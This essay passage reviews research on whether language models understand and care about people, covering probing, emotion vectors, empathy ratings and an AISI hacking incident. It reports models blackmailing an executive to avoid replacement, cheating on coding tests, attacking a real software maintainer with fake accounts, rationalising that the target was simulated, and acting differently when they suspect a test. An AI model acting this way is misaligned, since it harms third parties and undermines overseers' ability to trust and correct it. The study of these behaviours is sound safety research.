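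To tie with champion debaters at human speed, the AI still had to follow what each person said and respond to their objections, which takes at least some understanding of what they thought. But a test of the mindreading itself would have to hold the amount of information constant and compare an AI that could adapt its case to each listener with one that couldn't.

By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the experts' effect was no longer detectable.

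### What a high score shows

Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI that can predict people without having a human brain. Language models can already do much of this, at least when someone has described the people's situation in words. Memorization can't explain all of this ability, because GPT-5 adapted to new opponents and worked out how to give characters particular beliefs in hundreds of different arrangements. We can't tell from the scores how a model does this, including whether it represents other people the way it represents itself.

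The scores also don't measure caring, however high they are. The right answer to a question about Olivia depends only on what Olivia believes or feels, so a model gets the same mark whether or not it cares what happens to her. The nurse, the con artist and an AI that enjoyed people's suffering could all get full marks. In the expected utility formula, the tests measure how good a system's *P* is.

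A low score on a false-belief test wouldn't show indifference either. Michael, the 15-month-old who brought his teddy bear to a crying friend, couldn't have predicted where Maxi would look for the chocolate.

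## Whether language models represent others as they represent themselves

Soares predicted in 2022 that an AI's models of people would probably have a different format from its model of itself. Researchers can now partly test this, because they can examine and change the numbers inside a language model. The prediction seems to be wrong about how current language models represent emotions, but using the same format for themselves and others hasn't made them reliably kinder.

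### Probing and steering

A language model turns each word or part of a word in its input into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it revises in each successive layer. Each list specifies a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept such as fear often corresponds to a direction.

*Probing* tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers collect activations *x* from texts they have already labeled, for example as being about frightened or calm people, and train a simple classifier on them:

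P(frightened) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the classifier also does well on new texts, the information is there in a form that is easy to read. But the model may not use it, just as the wear on a car's tyres contains information about the roads it has been on without affecting where the car goes next.

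*Steering* tests whether the information affects the model's behavior. While the model is running, researchers change its activations *x* to *x* + α*d*, where *d* is the direction being tested and α sets the strength. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network, so careful studies also try random directions.

### What a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on a small model, Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. Noor still believes the statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", but a reader who knows about the swap can tell it is false. Zhu and colleagues trained probes to classify such statements as true or false from each point of view, using the activations of the model's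 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

Many heads encoded the reader's view. Most predicted Noor's view no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers was more than 80 percent accurate. Steering the most informative heads towards "true for Noor, false for the reader" raised the model's score on false-belief questions from 33 to 66 percent, but lowered its score on true-belief questions from 95 to 85 percent. Steering in random directions made almost no difference.

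Strengthening Noor's view on its own didn't help either, but weakening the reader's view raised the false-belief score to 49 percent. This looks like the curse of knowledge. The model had some information about what Noor believed, but the facts of the story outweighed it.

The study is less relevant to Soares's prediction than its title suggests. It uses "self" to mean the view of the all-knowing reader, which is roughly what the model has been told. It doesn't test how the model represents itself as something that acts or has preferences.

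*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how larger models keep track of beliefs. It explains how Llama-3-70B seems to handle a story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does.

1. It labels everything by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second".
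2. It stores the labels for the character and the container alongside the drink.
3. When someone asks what Carla believes is in the cup, it uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the label of the matching drink, "second".
4. It looks back at the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test this, Prakash and colleagues copied activations into the original story from another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. If the activations contained the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If they contained only the label "first", it should output "beer", the first drink in the original story, although that is the wrong answer to both questions. The model output "beer" when the activations came from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they came from after layer 56.

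This is more like a stage manager's list of which actor has which prop than like putting oneself in Carla's place. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that an AI could predict a person without entering that person's state, at least when the beliefs are this simple.

Bob and Carla are both characters in a story, so this study doesn't show how the model represents itself either. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which the model is one of the players in a room. It has to act on what it knows and what the others know, including when they know something it doesn't. The researchers found selective deficits in how models track their own mental states. If models used exactly the same process for themselves and for others, we would expect the same deficits in how they track others' mental states.

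### Whether a user's feelings reach the reply

Emotions are a better test of Soares's prediction than beliefs about milk, which don't involve suffering. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) asked whether a model represents a user's emotion and carries it into the reply. They studied Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model by current standards, using descriptions of situations that people had labeled with one of ten emotions.

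A probe on the model's eleventh layer identified the emotion 63.6 percent of the time. Guessing would get 10 percent, but a classifier that used only which words appeared got 54.6 percent. So the model represents something beyond the vocabulary, though not much. The probe was no better than the word-based classifier at telling "afraid" from "terrified".

The researchers then gave the model 200 messages from users, such as one from a man who said a goose had stolen his toupee. They measured how closely the model's activations pointed in the direction of the user's emotion, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the model's replies, and the reply scored lower than the message in 77 percent of cases. The score fell most for furious users and rose slightly for grateful ones.

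This fall may not mean that the model recognizes feelings and then drops them. A night nurse who answers a terrified patient calmly would show the same fall, and we wouldn't want the nurse to sound terrified. Bollepally and colleagues recognize this, and say they would need human ratings to tell whether the replies were suitable. The prompt also described the model as a medical assistant, which may have made its replies calmer. The labels described the whole situation, not the first message, so one message labeled "furious" says only that the user spent five hours baking a cake.

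### The same emotions for everyone

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector.

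These vectors came from stories about fictional characters, but they also respond to the user's situation and to what the assistant is about to say. When a user reports being fired after fifteen years, the "loving" vector becomes more active just before the assistant replies. The vectors reflect more than the feelings users report. When a user says they feel great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the "terrified" vector is more active than when the dose is 1,000 milligrams.

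To test whether the model represents the assistant's emotions in a special way, the researchers used dialogues that set the human's and the assistant's emotions separately. The model represented the human's anger during the human's turn in much the same way as the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. It used a different set of directions for the emotions of whoever wasn't speaking. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so a reading on one gives almost no information about the other. Neither set was specific to the human or the assistant, and replacing them with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar results.

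So the same emotion representations serve users, fictional characters and the assistant, contrary to what Soares expected. But his worry still has some basis, because while the assistant is speaking, the model represents the assistant's sadness along one direction and the user's along another. It can therefore distinguish the two, much as the baby in the earlier example could stop valuing its sister's hugs once it had a small label for whose hug it was.

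The researchers started with vectors from stories about people and then looked for them in the assistant. This is a good way to find what the two have in common, but it could easily miss representations peculiar to the assistant, which the researchers say they can't rule out. They also found no lasting mood. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, though the model can use earlier ones.

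### What the emotion vectors do

The vectors affect conduct. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In another, it had to write code to pass tests that it couldn't pass honestly, and could cheat by exploiting a pattern in them. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by 5 percent of the typical size of its activations:

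| Steering | Blackmailed Kyle | Cheated on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the released version too often recognized the scenario as a test. The coding figures are for a single task, but the effect was similar across seven. When the researchers steered towards "desperate", the model sometimes cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

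Steering also changed which activities the model said it preferred. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

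Sofroniew and colleagues call these *functional emotions*, meaning that they influence behavior roughly as the emotion would in a person. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

### Made from models of people

This sharing may arise because language models learn about people before they are trained to play an assistant. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that predicting text requires some representation of its author's beliefs and aims. For example, to predict the rest of a document that begins by introducing evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to infer what else its author probably believes, even though few authors think rutabagas are sentient.

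Developers then train the model to write the part of one character, the assistant. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) traces through several writers the view that the model computes many characters and the assistant is one of them. The developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the emotion study, similarly says that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics.

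The emotion study fits this explanation. Sonnet 4.5's pattern of emotion activations was similar before and after its training as an assistant, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on upsetting ones. The training mostly changed which emotions were active, increasing gloomy ones and reducing exuberant ones.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence, that a theory about people predicted how a change would spread through an AI's character. The theory, which cognitive behavioural therapy relies on, is that a single belief about oneself, such as being worthless, affects what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try. The researchers trained ten models only on brief reactions that such a belief would produce. The models' answers then shifted towards the belief in all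 the other parts of a questionnaire that clinicians had developed, by 14 to 24 percentage points.

Soares's prediction describes today's assistants poorly, because the models have learned representations of our emotions from us and use them for the assistant. The comparison with an actor playing a drunk also looks weaker, because the representations that portray the assistant as desperate help determine what the model does, so it wouldn't be much comfort if the model weren't desperate itself.

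However, some representations seem specific to the model. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) describes a study in which Tagliabue and colleagues found a pain-related direction in 25 models. It responded to harm aimed at the model but not at the user, which is close to what Soares predicted. Models may also have a source of information about themselves that they lack about others. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models can recognize concepts in their own activations and can strengthen their representation of aquariums when told to think about aquariums. Asking models about their feelings wouldn't settle the matter, because self-reports are weak evidence, as van Duijn and colleagues also note.

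Soares was also writing about AIs far more capable than current models and trained much more to achieve results. That training could make the assistant less like the people it was modeled on, and studies of current models can't show whether it will.

### Shared representations without shared motives

Even if the formats stay the same, the AI won't necessarily care about others. In one transcript from the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector rises sharply when the model reads an email in which Kyle begs a colleague not to reveal the affair, and it is active again when the model considers its own situation and decides to blackmail him. The model uses the same representation for Kyle's desperation and for the assistant's, and it treats Kyle's as leverage.

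Sharing a user's emotion could make an assistant behave worse. The steering results suggest that a model that picked up a user's desperation might cut corners or threaten someone. This is only a guess, because the researchers raised the desperation vector artificially.

The "loving" vector also differs from concern. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and had become afraid to paint. Without steering, the model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With strong steering towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift.

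Berg and Kaiser came closer to testing whether a bad state attached to somebody else affects a model's own choices. They had models write about visits to two places with meaningless names, like Zone K7 and Zone M2, and steered the models towards a good or bad state during the visits to one of the zones. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. Five of the seven models clearly tended to avoid a zone associated with a bad state, even when the text in context was identical and only the stored activations differed.

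The effect was about as large when the text described *another person's* visit. The steering also had about as large an effect on the model's predictions of what a third person would choose, although that person had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model had marked the zone itself as bad. This would explain the first result without Millidge's prediction that something bad for someone else would count as bad for the model. Similarly, if you hear that a stranger got food poisoning at a restaurant, you may avoid the restaurant without feeling sorry for the stranger.

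In one family of models, the effect was nearly absent before the models were trained as assistants. It emerged mainly when developers trained them on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Training on human text may therefore teach a model to represent good and bad states, while later training determines how much those representations influence its choices.

### Frog and Toad

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for the same kind of sharing in networks small enough to trace by hand. The networks played a game in which Frog and Toad lose energy as they hop across rough ground. A player who runs out of energy gets stuck, and the other soon does too, because the screen advances only if both players do. Frog can hop, jump for flies, leap ahead, or give Toad some energy.

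Wyrick measured how much each unit's activity increased when Frog was in distress and when Toad was, and used the smaller increase as the unit's score, so that only units that responded to both would score high. In one network, four of the 17 units in the first layer behaved like mirror neurons. One of them had an activity of 0.003 when neither player was in distress, 0.054 when Frog was, and 0.039 when Toad was.

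Wyrick then traced the connections from these units to the network's moves. One route ran almost entirely through the mirror units and led to leaping ahead, which gets Frog away from the rough ground. A second used only units that told the two players apart and led to helping Toad. A third combined both kinds of unit and also led to helping. Wyrick calls the third route a functional analogue of affective empathy, whereas the first is more like the reaction of Batson's distressed onlooker. The second route shows that the network could also help without mirroring.

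The mirror patterns were strongest early in training, soon after the network became fairly competent, and then weakened as it made fewer mistakes. That is roughly what Byrnes would expect if shared responses are partly errors a learner makes, though Wyrick doesn't interpret it that way.

This was a master's dissertation about very small networks. Wyrick inferred the routes from connection strengths, which is weaker evidence than disabling units and seeing what changes. Wyrick also acknowledges that the network has no identity, so "self" means the player whose moves it chooses. The network learned to help from millions of examples in which a program had already marked the best move for Frog's score, rather than discovering helping on its own, so its training never required a trade-off between helping Toad and doing well.

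## Whether language models act on what they know of others' interests

The best language models can usually work out what someone believes or feels from a written description, but they may not act on that knowledge. Researchers have to judge whether a model cares by how it behaves, and several kinds of behavior are easy to mistake for concern.

Suppose a phone company tells its AI assistant to discourage customers from cancelling. A woman writes in to change her billing address and mentions that her husband has died. The assistant can see that she is still paying for his phone.

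1. *Warm wording.* It says how sorry it is for her loss.
2. *Recognizing harm when asked.* If someone asks whether the extra charge is bad for her, it says yes.
3. *Avoiding harm unprompted.* It leaves her husband's name off the confirmation letter, though nobody told it to.
4. *Accepting a cost.* It tells her about his phone and she cancels it, which counts against the assistant's target.

A con artist might do everything on this list except tell her about the phone.

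Sacrifice is harder to identify in an AI than in a person. A nurse who stays late to comfort a patient loses sleep, but a chatbot loses nothing by answering at two in the morning. For current models, the closest equivalent to losing sleep is probably failing at a task, because developers train them so heavily to complete tasks.

### Why people rate AI as compassionate

Models are very good at writing warmly. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) showed 556 people short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with two replies, one written by GPT-4 and one by a person. The human writers were the five most compassionate from a group of ten in the first two experiments, and trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line in the last two.

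Participants in the first experiment rated replies for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5, giving GPT-4's an average of 4.08 and the selected writers' 3.50. The crisis line volunteers' replies averaged 3.47, against 4.08 for GPT-4's. When participants were told who had written each reply, GPT-4's lead over the volunteers fell from 0.83 to 0.38 points.

These participants judged replies to somebody else. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and choose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. They chose a human 58 percent of the time, but when they later read replies from the sources they had chosen, they rated the AI's about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale. The human replies came from strangers, so replies from friends might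 have been rated higher.

Participants also thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies. Effort is usually a sign that someone cares, because people have a limited amount of it. The psychologist Desmond Ong, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, points out that an AI is always available and never tired. That makes it pleasant to talk to, but its patience is very weak evidence that it cares.

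People seem to want more from a message than the right words. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues ran nine studies with over 6,000 participants, described in Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). Participants rated the same messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. According to Nautilus, 40 percent of people in one of Perry's experiments were willing to wait up to two years for a human's reply.

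Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, argued that AI expressions of empathy could relieve a lot of suffering, partly because an AI doesn't get tired or favour its own ethnic group. They also warned that unconditional sympathy might encourage people to behave badly. They deliberately set aside whether the empathy is real, which critics consider the main question. Wenger and colleagues summarize the critics' argument that an AI has no emotions and no genuine motivation to relieve anyone's suffering, so its empathy is fake and perhaps deceptive. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* warns instead that people will stop asking each other for sympathy and stop giving it, which could happen even if AIs did care.

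The two sides are mostly answering different questions, since a lonely person may feel better after talking to a chatbot whether or not it cares about them. But the critics conclude too quickly that a machine without feelings is not motivated by concern for others. If recognizing someone's need without emotion can be enough to produce concern, as it might be in humans, such a machine could still have that motive, and we could find out only from its behavior.

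The ratings don't measure concern for others. The crisis line volunteers give their time to help strangers, which is good evidence of concern, yet their replies scored below GPT-4's.

### An attack on a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave several models a hacking challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had real internet access, and their usual safeguards were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of these, the model tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and used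 fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. The attempt did no harm.

Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the challenge incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often models do such things in ordinary use, though a better one to what a model does when it would fail at its task unless it interfered with somebody.

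Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute then recreated the situation without real internet access, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted Mythos 5 just before the attack, from a summary of its earlier work. To this summary they added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

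With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

So an order affected Mythos 5 far more than facts about the person it was about to harm. If it had cared strongly about that person, the facts should have mattered more than the order, or at least made some difference. Weak concern is harder to rule out, because if the task always outweighed it, the attack rate would still have stayed at 100 percent.

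Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was simulated, which could be offered as a defense of its behavior, but its reasons were bad. For example, the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and counted how often models used them. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning* and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

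Mythos 5's belief that the maintainer was simulated is a weak excuse, for much the same reason as that of a driver who feels a bump and decides too quickly that it was a branch. The driver may sincerely believe it, but a driver who cared about other people would have stopped to look.

The models often didn't consider whether their attacks would harm real people or systems. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about such harm. In this they resemble the psychopathic prisoners in Drayton's study, who didn't seem to take another person's point of view unless asked.

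Other models besides Mythos 5 had this gap. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

### Holding back, and the reasons for it

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a message describing earlier attempts that had failed, so a model that refused to attack an outsider gave up one of its remaining chances of success. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for runs in which it didn't, the main reason found in its reasoning. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

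| Model | Attempted attacks | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

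Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable version might have gone ahead. But Opus 5 called one such attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". This kind of restraint, even when it somewhat hurts performance on the task, seems to be common among the newer Anthropic models.

The category "out of scope or harmful" combines two different motives. A model that stops because the target is outside its instructions is following a rule, while one that stops because somebody would get hurt may be showing concern. These results don't show how often each reason was decisive, and a model could mention harm simply because it had learned that good refusals mention it.

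The newer models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the more recent Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how to explain the improvement.

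GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. This makes its attack rate hard to interpret, because it may have attacked more often than it would have if it had believed that anyone could get hurt.

The problem seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for how often a model both internally treated an audit as a test and let this influence a choice: 32 percent for Opus 5, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount the good results.

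### Whether Claude cares as people do

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it hopes that Claude has "warmth and care for the humans it interacts with and beyond". It prefers to cultivate values and judgment, including "genuine care and ethical motivation", rather than rely on strict rules. As cheema notes, Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

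These statements describe Anthropic's aims. Because Anthropic uses the constitution in training, we should expect Claude to say that it cares about people, whether the training produced concern or only taught it to talk that way.

Skeptics think training probably taught the model to imitate concern for others without having it. They argue that human concern came from our ancestry and our similar brains, whereas training only rewarded the model for writing what a caring character would write. One skeptic compares the model to an actor who follows a distraught man around for a week and learns to copy his distress perfectly. A doctor then offers both of them a cure for the man's mother for $100,000. The man hands over everything he has, but the actor sees no reason to pay.

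The example illustrates well why trade-offs matter, but it assumes that the model resembles the actor. The best reply is that character traits tend to spread well beyond the situations in which a model learned them. For instance, training models on a few narrow reactions shifted their answers across a whole questionnaire about beliefs. If a model carries a character's humour and reasoning into situations nobody trained it for, skeptics have to explain why it wouldn't also carry over the character's concern for others. They can point out that developers also train models heavily on mathematics, coding and long tasks, and that this training rewards results and may give a model quite different motives.

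Skeptics mostly expect the difference between understanding others' interests and caring about them to show when an AI has much more power, such as the opportunity to take over the world, which nobody can safely test. Their opponents reply that it would be an odd coincidence if a model's caring never failed before then, so researchers should be able to see it fail earlier, perhaps in an elaborate game that gives the model a lot of power over other characters. Skeptics answer that a clever model would recognize the game as a test, and that how it behaves with some power doesn't show how it would behave with far more.

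The Mythos 5 experiments partly support both sides. A model that answered questions well did the wrong thing during a long, difficult task, which is the kind of failure skeptics predicted. But the model had nothing like the power to take over the world, and researchers could reproduce and study the failure, as the skeptics' opponents said they should be able to.

People also sometimes act differently from how they say they would. Most of Milgram's volunteers presumably wouldn't have expected to give the shocks, but many did, despite having human brains and a human upbringing. Mythos 5's conduct is evidence that its concern was weak or absent in that situation, but not that a language model's concern must be different in kind from ours.

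### Observations that would help

A better experiment would change the stakes for a person while keeping the instructions the same. Suppose a model has to free up storage space to finish a job, and the easiest way is to delete a stranger's family photographs. Nobody has told the model whether it may delete them. The researchers vary whether the stranger has other copies and whether anyone could find out who deleted the photographs.

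| What drives the model | Other copies exist | Only copies, people would find out | Only copies, nobody would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the job | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Avoiding trouble for itself | Deletes | Keeps | Deletes |
| A rule against touching others' files | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Concern for the owner | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps |

Concern for the owner is the only explanation that predicts the model will delete the photographs when deleting them does no harm and keep them when deleting them would, whether or not anyone would know. The model never talks to the owner, so warm wording wouldn't affect the result. This matters because chatbots are trained to be courteous mostly to the person they are talking to.

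One experiment wouldn't be enough, since a model might have learned the narrower rule "never destroy the only copy of anything". Researchers would need to test many unfamiliar kinds of harm, including some that no simple rule covers. They could also make the alternative to deleting more burdensome and see when the model deletes anyway, much as Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues offered more food pellets for pressing the harmful lever. As with the wire supplier, weak concern might protect the owner only while restraint requires little sacrifice.

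Batson's method of making escape easy suggests another test. Researchers could let the model check whose photographs they are, which would take some time. A model concerned about the owner would check, and would do so more often when the possible loss was greater, whereas a model that was only avoiding an unpleasant conclusion would have a reason not to look. Mythos 5 was eager to believe that the maintainer was simulated, which suggests that it would do badly on this test.

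It would also help to test cases where concern for people and pleasing them lead to different actions. One skeptic suggests a case where the only way to help someone is to do something that seems hurtful to them and that they will never understand, like taking a frightened cat to the vet. An assistant trained for approval would have no reason to do this. But we should be careful about rewarding it, because an AI that overrides people's wishes for their own good could be dangerous even if its concern were real.

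The hardest condition to create is one in which the model believes nobody would find out. A model that suspects a test will assume that the researchers are watching, so it will keep the photographs if it is trying to look good. Researchers might try to find the model's internal representation of being tested and weaken it by steering. If the model then stopped keeping the photographs, its earlier restraint probably depended on believing it was being watched. Continued restraint would be better evidence of concern than any self-report, provided the steering hadn't also changed how the model represented the owner.
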